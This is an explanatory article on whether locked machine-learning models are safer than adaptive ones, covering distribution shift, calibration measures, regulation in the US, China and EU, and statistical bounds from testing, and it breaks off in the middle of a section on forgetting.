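# Whether locked machine-learning models are safer than models that keep adapting

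## Locked models, adaptive models and what changes around them

A machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs into an output. A computer program creates it by fitting it to examples. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of disease, banks to score loan applications, and email services to filter spam. The developer of a locked model fixes the function before anyone uses it, while an adaptive model keeps changing in use. The choice affects safety because the world that supplies the inputs also changes. People who favour locking argue that nobody can properly test or predict a model that keeps changing. Opponents answer that a locked model grows less accurate as the world changes, often without anyone noticing. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where errors can injure people and regulators ask for proof.

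### What locking fixes

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in medical use, shows what there is to fix. It computes a probability p from a patient's measurements x₁, x₂ and so on (age, say, or white-cell count) by the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The numbers w₀, w₁, w₂ are the model's parameters, which determine the output for each input. A neural network's parameters do the same, but there are far more of them, sometimes billions. Training chooses their values. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes this as a search for the function f with the smallest average error over n past examples, (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)). Here yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, and L measures how far the output is from it, for instance by the squared difference. The method assumes that the people on whom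 a hospital will use f come from the same population as the people in the examples.

A locked model's parameters stop changing when training ends. A patient with given measurements therefore gets the same probability on the first day of use and in the tenth year, and the function in use is still the one the developer tested before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew the same distinction in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which defines an adaptive algorithm as one that may give a different output for the same inputs.

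Locking a model does not keep its output equally useful. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville runs a model that estimates each arriving patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked its monthly results in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. During the first year, clinicians had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who was truly at risk. In February 2021 that number rose to about 136, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was still about 22.

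### From locked to adaptive

Between a function that never changes and one that changes with every patient lie several common practices. Nearest to full locking is recalibration, which leaves the model's insides alone and corrects only its final probabilities, by the formula

log-odds(new p) = a + b × log-odds(old p)

where the log-odds of p is log(p / (1 − p)). Staff estimate a and b from recent patients whose outcomes they know. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, use a still smaller correction that keeps b at 1 and estimates only a. So long as b is positive, the formula moves every probability without changing the order in which the model ranks patients. That is its safety and also its limit: if the model has begun to rank the wrong patients highest, recalibration cannot help.

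Periodic retraining goes further. The developer fits a new version offline on newer data, tests it, and releases it locked. The American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk models twice a year, while *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports refitting a model as often as every week. The model stays fixed between releases, but its behaviour can change abruptly at each one. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and receives two different diagnoses. The newer one is not necessarily right. If two hospitals retrain the same product on their own patients, their copies will also come to give different results. More retraining does not always improve accuracy. Davis and colleagues point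 out that a full refit may do no better than recalibration, and that it can fit the noise when recent patients are few.

In online learning the model updates while it is in service. Each time a correct answer y arrives for an input x, the program nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

w(new) = w(old) − η × (slope of the error L(y, f(x)) with respect to w)

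The step size η controls both how fast the model follows new data and how fast it can lose what it learned before, which researchers call forgetting. Online learning needs correct answers, and in medicine these may take weeks to arrive. For example, confirming that a patient was not readmitted to hospital within 30 days takes 30 days. Online learning also leaves no natural pause for testing the new version, and it gives outsiders who can supply data a way to corrupt the model, known as poisoning.

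Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using only its inputs, without the correct answers. It usually relies on a stand-in for correctness, such as making the model's predictions more confident or re-centring its internal averages on the new data. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces brighter images, the model can adjust to the new brightness on the first morning. But without correct answers, nothing in the procedure itself distinguishes helpful adjustments from harmful ones.

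Much of the debate depends on which of these practices a writer means. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, call a system adaptive if its behaviour may change after release through ongoing learning, recalibration or scheduled updates. Davis and colleagues write that health care still relies mostly on "static models that will require periodic updating". A model that a hospital refits every January is therefore adaptive as Lee and colleagues use the term, but static as Davis and colleagues use theirs. Someone who opposes "adaptive" models because of online learning and someone who defends them because of yearly refits may hardly disagree. Evidence about one practice also should not count for or against another without an argument that the two share the relevant risk.

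### How the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The term covers several kinds of change, each of which calls for a different remedy. All of them threatened a project at the Kepler University Hospital in Linz, Austria. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate from routine blood tests, age, sex and type of admission whether a patient had COVID-19. They used the results of a laboratory test for the virus as the correct answers.

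The inputs can change. Inpatients made up 60% of the hospital's 2019 records but 88% of the patients in the 2020 data, and the average age of the 2020 patients rose from 57 in the months up to October to 61 in November and December. If a 70-year-old with given blood values was as likely to have the virus as before, and there were just more 70-year-olds, then P(x) changed but P(y | x) did not. Dockès and colleagues show that a flexible model with enough data may cope with this, because it has already learned the relation across the whole range of inputs. A model too simple to fit the whole range can fail, and the usual remedy is to refit it with more weight on the kinds of patient who are now common.

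The frequency of the outcome can change. In Linz, 291 of 6,504 cases (about 4.5%) were positive from March to October 2020, compared with 785 of 2,636 (about 30%) in November and December. If infected patients' blood looked the same as before, then P(y) changed while P(x | y) did not. The same blood result would then mean a much higher probability of infection, because infection had become more common. Bayes' rule can correct for this without retraining, by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new overall odds of infection to the old, which is about nine for Linz. If a model fitted on the March to October cases gave a patient a 10% chance of infection, the corrected figure for December would be about 50%.

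Finally, the relation between inputs and correct answers can itself change, which is called concept drift. When the answer causes the inputs, as an illness causes changes in blood values, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines concept drift as a change in P(x | y), meaning that the disease starts to look different. Roland and colleagues name new variants of the virus as one possible cause. Another is a change in the laboratory test or its threshold, which alters who counts as infected. The blood values of infected patients in Linz changed over the year, but that alone does not prove concept drift, because a change in who caught the virus could have had the same effect. In chest X-rays, a hazy pattern that doctors labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards be COVID-19 pneumonia. The image looks the same, so a monitor that watches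 only the inputs would miss the change, and detecting it requires new correct answers.

### Measuring a model that has gone stale

Researchers use several measures to tell whether any of these changes has damaged a model, and the measures can disagree. Suppose a model gives 100 patients an average risk of 20%, but only 10 of them fall ill.

| Group | Patients | Model's probability | Fell ill | Observed rate |
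|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 50 | 30% | 8 | 16% |
| Lower risk | 50 | 10% | 2 | 4% |
| All | 100 | 20% (average) | 10 | 10% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who fell ill had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 10 ill and 90 well patients make 900 pairs. The model orders 384 of them correctly and ties on 432, so its AUROC is (384 + 216) / 900, or 0.67. Halving every probability would not change this. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged,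 but even women at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the made-up model is poorly calibrated. Two numbers from the recalibration formula above summarise calibration. The calibration intercept is the value of a that best fits the observed outcomes when b stays at 1. Its ideal is 0, and a negative value means the probabilities are too high on average. Here it is about −0.85. The calibration slope is the best-fitting b when a and b are both fitted. Its ideal is 1, and a value below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Here it is about 1.1, so the spread of the probabilities is nearly right and only their level is wrong. If 6 and 4 patients had fallen ill instead of 8 and 2, the slope would have been about 0.33,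 because the predictions would have greatly exaggerated a small real difference between the groups.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower is better, and the score depends on both ranking and calibration. The example scores 0.098. Predicting 10% for all 100 patients would score better, at 0.090, although it does not distinguish between patients. Recalibrating only the intercept changes the 30% and 10% predictions to about 15.5% and 4.5% and lowers the score to 0.086.

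These differences affect who gets treated. With a treatment cut-off of 20%, the uncorrected model sends 50 people whose real risk is 16% for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a comparison of two British heart-disease models on two million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for the well-calibrated model and 0.776 for the other, which overestimated risk. At the customary 20% cut-off, however, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selected 206.

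In Linz, the best model that Roland and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.92 on randomly chosen patients from 2020, but 0.81 when they trained on data up to October and tested on the following two months. The rise in infections cannot explain the drop by itself, because AUROC does not depend on how many patients are ill or well. Changes in the patients and in the disease are more likely causes. Part of the drop may also have occurred because most of the year's infections came after October, so the model in the later test was trained on far fewer infected patients.

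A hospital that monitors only AUROC may also be late to notice a model's decline. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four hospital systems whose parameters stayed fixed in service and found that calibration often worsened before any change in AUROC appeared.

### Net risk over a service life

Locked and adaptive models are best compared by net risk, meaning the expected harm over the whole time a model is in service, including harm from drift, bad updates and attacks. The main hazard of a locked model is that it goes out of date while people continue to trust it, whereas an adaptive model may learn something false, by accident or because someone intended it, and affect decisions before anyone has checked. Attackers can still craft inputs that fool a locked model, and an adaptive model can still go out of date if it adapts too slowly.

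*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019, with a 10% cut-off for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. A 10% cut-off implies that one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, so the drift was roughly equivalent to 1.8 more missed cases per 100 patients, or about 18 a year in a unit that admits 1,000 patients annually.

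Suppose that updating the model removed all of that loss, but that an update went wrong in one year out of ten. Updating would still lower net risk unless the bad year added more than about 180 missed cases. A bad update should rarely cause that many if each release is tested first and staff can restore the old version. It might if the model learns continuously and nobody monitors it, particularly if many hospitals run the same model. A hospital can estimate the loss from drift using its own records, but the likelihood and size of a bad update, which matter just as much to the calculation, are much harder to know in advance.

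## Who argues for locking, who argues for adaptation, and what the rules allow

Regulators had to choose between locked and adaptive models before anyone knew how often updates go wrong. Their rules, and the papers that defend or attack them, show what people believe and why, but not which choice injures fewer patients.

### The case for locking

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a locked program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) report in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that every other machine-learning device the agency had reviewed by 2020 was also locked. A maker whose algorithm changed through use would probably have needed a new review. Liu and Yu (2026) report in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* that China's regulator,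 the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), forbids outright any learning while a device is in use. Both agencies inherited procedures for products such as drugs, which do not change after approval.

The philosophers Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, warn that a device that keeps learning in a hospital may pick up a dangerous association from its new data. Their example is a model that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did survive more often in the records, because hospitals treated them more intensively, but a doctor who relied on the rating would have sent home people who needed urgent care. The model learned this association in its original training, however, so the example does not show that learning in service produces more errors of this kind.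 A locked model can carry the same error for its whole service life, but locking gives people time to find the error in a version that will not change after the search.

Forgetting is more specific to models that keep learning. In *Continual Learning*, a doctoral thesis on neural networks that learn from a sequence of datasets, Lesort (2020) traces it to the assumption in ordinary training that all examples come from one unchanging distribution. When the distribution changes during training, new examples interfere with what the network already knows and can erase it. Hatherley and Sparrow add that an attacker who crafts an input to fool a locked model spoils one output, whereas an attacker who corrupts an adaptive model's data may spoil every later use of the model.

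Hatherley and Sparrow's most distinctive concern is fairness between patients. Copies of an adaptive device that learn at different hospitals diverge, so a patient who moves between hospitals may face different risks from what is nominally the same product. Some copies may stop improving while others get better. A regulator would have to monitor each copy separately, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one will fail badly. Developers can prevent this divergence through federated learning, which trains a shared model on data from every site without moving patient records. But a single model may serve the largest group of patients well and a minority badly. Hatherley and Sparrow accept that learning from local patients could help groups under-represented in the original training data. Their argument therefore does not always favour locking, since a locked model also applies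 the same function to everyone.

They also ask whether a patient can properly consent to treatment by a device whose current risks nobody can state. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) take this further in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* They start from the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics from the 1970s, which separates medical practice, meant to benefit the individual patient, from research, meant to produce knowledge that applies more widely. They argue that training a model on patients' data is research, and that learning after release continues the same process. Patients whose data refine the model would usually benefit as much from a copy that did not learn from them, so the learning mainly serves other people. On this argument, patients treated with such a device would be research subjects, entitled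 to an ethics board's review and, in most cases, to choose whether to take part.

The classification matters because it would check makers' incentives. A maker gains from the records of a patient with a rare condition, and might encourage doctors to use the device on that patient without a medical reason. Sparrow and colleagues allow one clear exception, for devices that learn from one person for that person's benefit, such as an implant that learns to predict its wearer's seizures, provided that no other device uses the results.

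One objection to calling a model's continued learning research is that hospitals constantly study their own records to improve their services, and nobody calls that research. Sparrow and colleagues grant that the comparison is more plausible when a model learns from one site's patients to treat them better. They still reject it as a general rule, because the learning carries risk and changes the relationship between patient and clinician. The disagreement depends on the purpose of an update. Correcting a model's probabilities for one hospital resembles maintenance, while improving a product for sale elsewhere resembles research. If their argument is right, it also applies beyond online learning, since a maker who collects this year's records to fit next year's locked version is using today's patients to benefit later ones. One remedy Sparrow and colleagues propose is to let a few devices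 learn under research rules and then pass the results to the rest, which is close to periodic retraining.

Hatherley gives the example of a doctor who receives different diagnoses for identical findings before and after a model is updated. The underlying problem, which Hatherley calls "update opacity", arises when even experts who inspect a model cannot explain why its current version and an earlier one give different outputs for the same input. This is dangerous because doctors who work with a model learn where it tends to fail and come to expect those failures. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that an update can make this knowledge unreliable, so that people and model together perform worse until the people learn how the new version behaves.

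Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of the problem, the compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old version of a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 930. The new version is better overall, but if it fails in 45 of the 900 cases that the old one got right, doctors will meet 45 errors where experience has taught them to trust the model. C, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, is then 855/900, or 0.95. Developers can try to keep C high, and Hatherley finds the other remedies weaker. Most tools for explaining a model's output deal only with the current version. A written notice of changes describes the model in general, which helps little with a particular patient, and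 staff could not keep up with such notices if the model changed every other day.

Human experts change their minds too, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley answers that a colleague can explain a change of opinion when asked, and that one model may influence millions of decisions. The answer is reasonable, but update opacity affects locked models at each new release as well as models that learn continuously. The only advantage of periodic retraining here is that the hospital knows when to warn its staff.

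### The case for adaptation

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, gave the regulators' dilemma its usual name, the "update problem". Once a regulator has found a learning device safe and effective, it can authorise only the version it examined or let the device keep learning. Babic and colleagues point out that much of the expected benefit of these devices comes from their ability to change. They want regulators to check whether a device remains reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly, relying more on continuous monitoring than on plans the maker writes in advance.

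Four months later the same four authors described how a rule meant to prevent bad updates can also prevent good ones. A maker who proposes an update has to pay for another review. By applying, the maker also in effect admits that the product on sale is deficient, and the FDA may then refuse the update or take a long time to decide. The safest commercial choice is therefore often to change nothing. If the model is drifting, patients suffer the consequences. Gerke and colleagues want regulators to watch for concept drift, changes in the kinds of patient, and instability.

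They also question how much a test before release can establish, even for a locked model, and regard its approval as provisional because doctors, staffing and insurers' payment rules all change around it. In one of the FDA's own examples, software watches a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and warns staff when the patient is about to become unstable. A retrained version gives its warning 15 minutes earlier, without missing more cases or raising more false alarms. The model has improved on every measure, yet nurses who see nothing wrong for a quarter of an hour after each alarm may begin to ignore the alarms. The example is a reason not to trust a locked model just because it once passed a test, or an update just because its figures went up.

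Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, reviewed papers from 2016 to 2020 and reported that locked algorithms are easier to assess but not inherently safer, and could do more harm than adaptive ones if they keep giving wrong results learned from outdated data. The review summarizes published arguments and does not compare outcomes. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen co-wrote this review and both papers by Babic, Gerke and their colleagues, while Hatherley or Sparrow is an author of each of the three ethical papers on the other side. The published argument about medical devices therefore involves fewer independent authors than the number of papers suggests.

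A bolder claim comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, chooses actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well they turned out. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, object to the usual practice of training a policy, fixing it and retraining it once it has become bad enough. In the update formula for online learning, fixing the policy means letting the step size η fall to zero. They argue that in most real settings it should never do so, because the world goes on changing in four ways:

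- The agent's own actions alter its surroundings. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like.
- Outside events alter them, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or a shift in the market.
- The goals change. When the owner adds a safety constraint, conduct that used to earn a high reward may no longer be acceptable.
- Situations arise that no finite period of training could have included, among them rare disasters that the agent has wrongly treated as impossible.

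A fixed policy will either degrade unsafely or need people to step in, and both carry risks. Behdin and colleagues conclude that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative".

They explicitly limit their defence of continual learning to what they call measurable deployment, where a trustworthy reward keeps arriving after release. Without a reward the model has nothing to learn from, and a failing sensor can supply a false one. A robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in the factory but very little in a home. Trustworthy feedback is often scarce in hospitals too. If a sepsis alarm leads nurses to treat a patient who then stays well, the record looks exactly like a false alarm, and a model that learned from it would become slower to warn.

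Even a reliable reward may measure the wrong thing, since a precise revenue figure doesn't measure injuries. Behdin and colleagues mention clicks, revenue and the share of suggestions that users accept, and their main examples of success are the code-completion tool Cursor Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft.

Some of the four changes threaten a learning agent as much as a fixed one. If an agent's actions change its surroundings, they also change the data it learns from next, which is how a feedback loop begins. No agent can learn from a rare disaster until one has happened, unless someone trains it to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. The four changes do show that a fixed policy in a changing world will tend to get worse. In a simulation by Behdin and colleagues, a fixed policy for controlling a pendulum failed as friction built up in the joint, while a policy that kept learning maintained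 its performance. But Behdin and colleagues do not weigh the harm from the fixed policy's decline against the harm from bad updates, which they would need to do to show that the fixed policy is no safer.

Their practical advice is more cautious than their slogan. They accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of learning, and their main objection is that people, rather than the agent, decide when it happens. They tell companies to monitor a learning system continually and to keep a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves. A fallback is useful because its behaviour is already known, so even these defenders of adaptation see a use for a locked model.

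### What the rules allow

American regulation takes a middle position between locking and adaptation, using predetermined change control plans. The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper and authorised the first ones as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit power to, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A new version, issued in August 2025, keeps the plan's three parts. Like most FDA guidance, it is not binding.

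To see how a plan could work, suppose the patient monitor's maker expects that more data will allow earlier warnings.

1. In the description of modifications, the maker names the specific change it intends, here an earlier alarm for the same condition in the same kinds of patient.
2. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will manage the new data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It might promise, for example, to release a new version only if that version misses no more cases and raises no more false alarms than the authorised one.
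3. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the change and says how it will limit the risks. This is where the maker should deal with nurses who stop believing an alarm that comes too early.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The guidance covers all three of the agency's main routes to market, from devices that closely resemble an existing product to those that carry the highest risk.
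5. After authorisation, the maker can make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. Some changes will still require a new application, as a summary on the legal news site Mondaq notes.

A plan can permit only periodic retraining within stated limits, without the model learning while it is in service. Its effect on safety depends on the protocol, because the FDA approves the method of testing and does not examine each new version before it reaches patients. A protocol with weak tests would therefore let poor updates through.

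Babic and colleagues objected to this approach when the FDA first proposed it, arguing that a plan covers only the changes a maker has foreseen, whereas monitoring can reveal the ones it has not. Hatherley and Sparrow complain that the FDA gave little indication in its 2019 proposal of how anyone would monitor devices in practice, and even suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves. Lee and colleagues argue that the American system accepts less delay before release and relies more on spotting trouble afterwards, which takes good data, software to detect drift and staff who know how to respond. Large hospitals are likelier to have these than small ones, and patients at a poorly equipped hospital might be the last to benefit from this monitoring if an authorised update went wrong.

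Chinese rules also allow some changes without a new review, although they keep the model locked in use. According to Liu and Yu, the NMPA classifies updates as major or minor. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major and goes back to the regulator. A change that comes only from new training data counts as major if the device's performance differs from the last registered version's by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise it is minor, and the manufacturer handles it through its own quality management system. Because the comparison is with the registered version and not the most recent one, a manufacturer cannot avoid review by splitting a large decline into small ones, at least if its tests are large enough to detect the total decline.

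Under that condition, whether an update counts as minor can depend on the size of the test. Suppose the registered version finds 180 of 200 cancers in a test, and a retrained version finds 170 of 200 others. The detection rate has fallen from 90% to 85%, but with so few cases the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the update would pass as minor. With 2,000 cancers in each test, the same fall would clearly be major. The rule also applies to improvements, so a maker whose new version is significantly better has to return for review.

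Liu and Yu concede that there is little direct evidence that the NMPA's approach makes devices safer. They note that medical AI has produced many research papers but few approved devices, and they take this as indirect evidence that review keeps weak systems off the market. The gap may equally reflect the cost of applying, which they describe as heavy for start-ups.

The European Union's AI Act does not forbid models from learning in use. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. The same paragraph exempts changes to a learning system that its provider determined at the time of the first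 assessment and described in the technical documentation, which resembles the American plan. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Medical devices must also satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own assessment before sale and its own controls on change. Lee and colleagues therefore see limited room in Europe for changes authorised in advance. They expect the stricter checks before release to make devices more predictable but also to keep outdated models in use for longer. Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, list the lack of guidance on continuously validating adaptive algorithms among the weaknesses of existing device regulation. European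 liability law, by contrast, encourages updates. According to Lee and colleagues, the revised Product Liability Directive expands manufacturers' duties to update their products and lets courts presume a defect when a maker cannot show adequate documentation or diligence after sale. A company that locks its model and then neglects it may therefore be liable for harm the model causes.

Aviation has moved more slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that stop learning before approval.

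Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes it harder to tell which parts of a device are locked, and by whom. Many companies build medical products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that belongs to another company. When the supplier updates that model, the device may behave differently even if its maker has not changed its own software. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which discusses this problem, among others. Covington reports that the agency holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks what contracts or technical controls would let makers detect a supplier's update and respond to it. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which device makers could refer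 to in their own applications.

In the paper, the FDA grades risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards. Babic and colleagues recommended a similar shift in 2019 for devices that learn in use, but a generative device may need the same monitoring even if it never learns from a patient. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion that changes no policy, so makers of generative devices do not yet know how much monitoring would be enough.

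## What theory says about a fixed model and a learning one

Whether monitoring after release can make up for less testing before release depends on how much a test proves. For a model that does not change, basic probability gives an exact answer, but only under conditions that rarely hold fully in a hospital or on a road.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a locked model fails in an unknown share p of cases, and its developer tests it on n cases drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is tiny when p is large, so a clean result is evidence against large values of p. At 95% confidence the developer can rule out every p that would make the chance smaller than 5%. The boundary lies where

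(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might take its risk to be zero. For the locked model, 3,000 clean tests put the failure rate below about 0.1%.

Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this, and few developers would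 leave their software unchanged for that long.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that every case is equally likely to fail. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. About 1,500 under-age faces, all correctly flagged, would support a claim of 99.8% reliability at 95% confidence. But such software is presumably more likely to mistake a 17-year-old for an adult than a 12-year-old, so the cases are not equally likely to fail, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the number as a rule of thumb. They also set the software's cut-off age after seeing the test results, and concede that this can make the software look more reliable than it is.

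The most fragile assumption is that the test cases resemble the cases in use. Suppose the model with 3,000 clean tests has a true failure rate of 0.1%, and 10% of its traffic then moves to a condition that nobody tested, where it fails 2% of the time. The total failure rate becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

which is nearly three times the tested limit, although no parameter has changed. The bound held only for the distribution that supplied the tests.

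Safety engineers deal with this by limiting the claim. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) separates the failure rate within a model's intended scope from the probability that someone uses it outside that scope. In its example, a model that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. That result sets no limit on the failure rate in France, so someone has to make sure that the model is used only in Germany. Even within the scope, the measured rate depends on how often difficult situations occur. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) treats every such rate as an approximation because nobody knows that frequency. A system may also pass its tests only because they were badly chosen. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly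 Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a faulty test generator that never produces the inputs on which the system fails, so running more of its tests would add no evidence of reliability.

These calculations are still useful. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that a claim should at least hold up in the best possible conditions, which the contributor calls "invariance of everything". If a developer's evidence doesn't support a claim even under those conditions, the claim is too strong.

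### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/n bound no longer applies after a parameter update unless the developer repeats the tests, because the new parameters define a different function and the 3,000 clean results came from the old one.

That record seems worth keeping when the new version closely resembles the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much evidence it provides about the new version. They imagine an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails in less than 0.1% of cases, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. They then look for the worst case consistent with both beliefs.

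| Clean tests of the new version | Highest expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The figure without tests is so high because the assessor has a 10% doubt about the new version and has set no limit on how bad it might be, so the calculation allows for it failing every time. The figure is an upper bound rather than a forecast, since hardly anyone would expect a retrained model to fail on every patient. A few tests of the new version lower the bound quickly, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. Further tests cannot bring it below the 0.1% that the assessor was willing to claim for the old system, unless the assessor also believes that the old system may have been perfect. The old record therefore has little value unless it is combined with new tests.

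Developers often retrain a model because they have found an error. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard earlier results and start counting again. With one failure in n tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, compared with about 3/n for no failures. If the failure came on the 100th test, showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 4,600 further clean tests, compared with 3,000 after a fresh start. If the failure came late in a long clean run, the fresh start can require more tests.

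Some safety evidence can be reused after a change. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes storing the safety argument for a factory vehicle as a tree, where each claim rests on a formula or a measurement that software can recheck. When something changes, the software marks the evidence that no longer holds. Engineers may then be able to repair the argument with more data, or may have to rebuild it. The method also applies to a locked model, because moving the same vehicle to a factory with narrower corridors can invalidate the argument too.

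With periodic retraining, the amount of evidence needed grows with the number of releases. A hospital that refits its model every week and wants to keep the 0.1% bound needs 3,000 new cases with known outcomes each week. If it reuses the same test cases and releases whichever version does best on them, the cases are no longer an independent sample. Statistical rules for accepting updates exist partly to control this problem. A model that learns from every patient cannot be tested this way because it changes before the test could be finished.

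### Why learning new data erases old ability

An update can also damage abilities that the old version had. A model with two inputs shows how. Let x₁ be 1 if a patient has a fever and x₂ be 1 if the white-cell count is high, and let the model's output for bacterial infection be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 1 means infected and 0 not infected. In the original records every infected patient had both signs, and training happened to produce w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Then a virus spreads, and the hospital sees patients with a fever, a normal white-cell count and no bacterial infection. The model wrongly outputs 1 for them.

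If the hospital trains on the new patients alone, each step lowers w₁ until it reaches 0. The weight w₂ doesn't change, because x₂ is 0 for all of them. The new patients then get the right answer, but the model also gives 0 to a patient with both signs, whom it used to classify correctly. This happens because the predictions for both kinds of patient depend on w₁, and the training error doesn't count mistakes on the old ones. The model could have fitted both groups with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Large neural networks forget for the same reason, but with millions of shared parameters instead of one.

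Penalty methods add a term to the training error that grows as the parameters move away from their old values. In the example, training would minimise

(error on new patients)² + λ × [(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 0)²]

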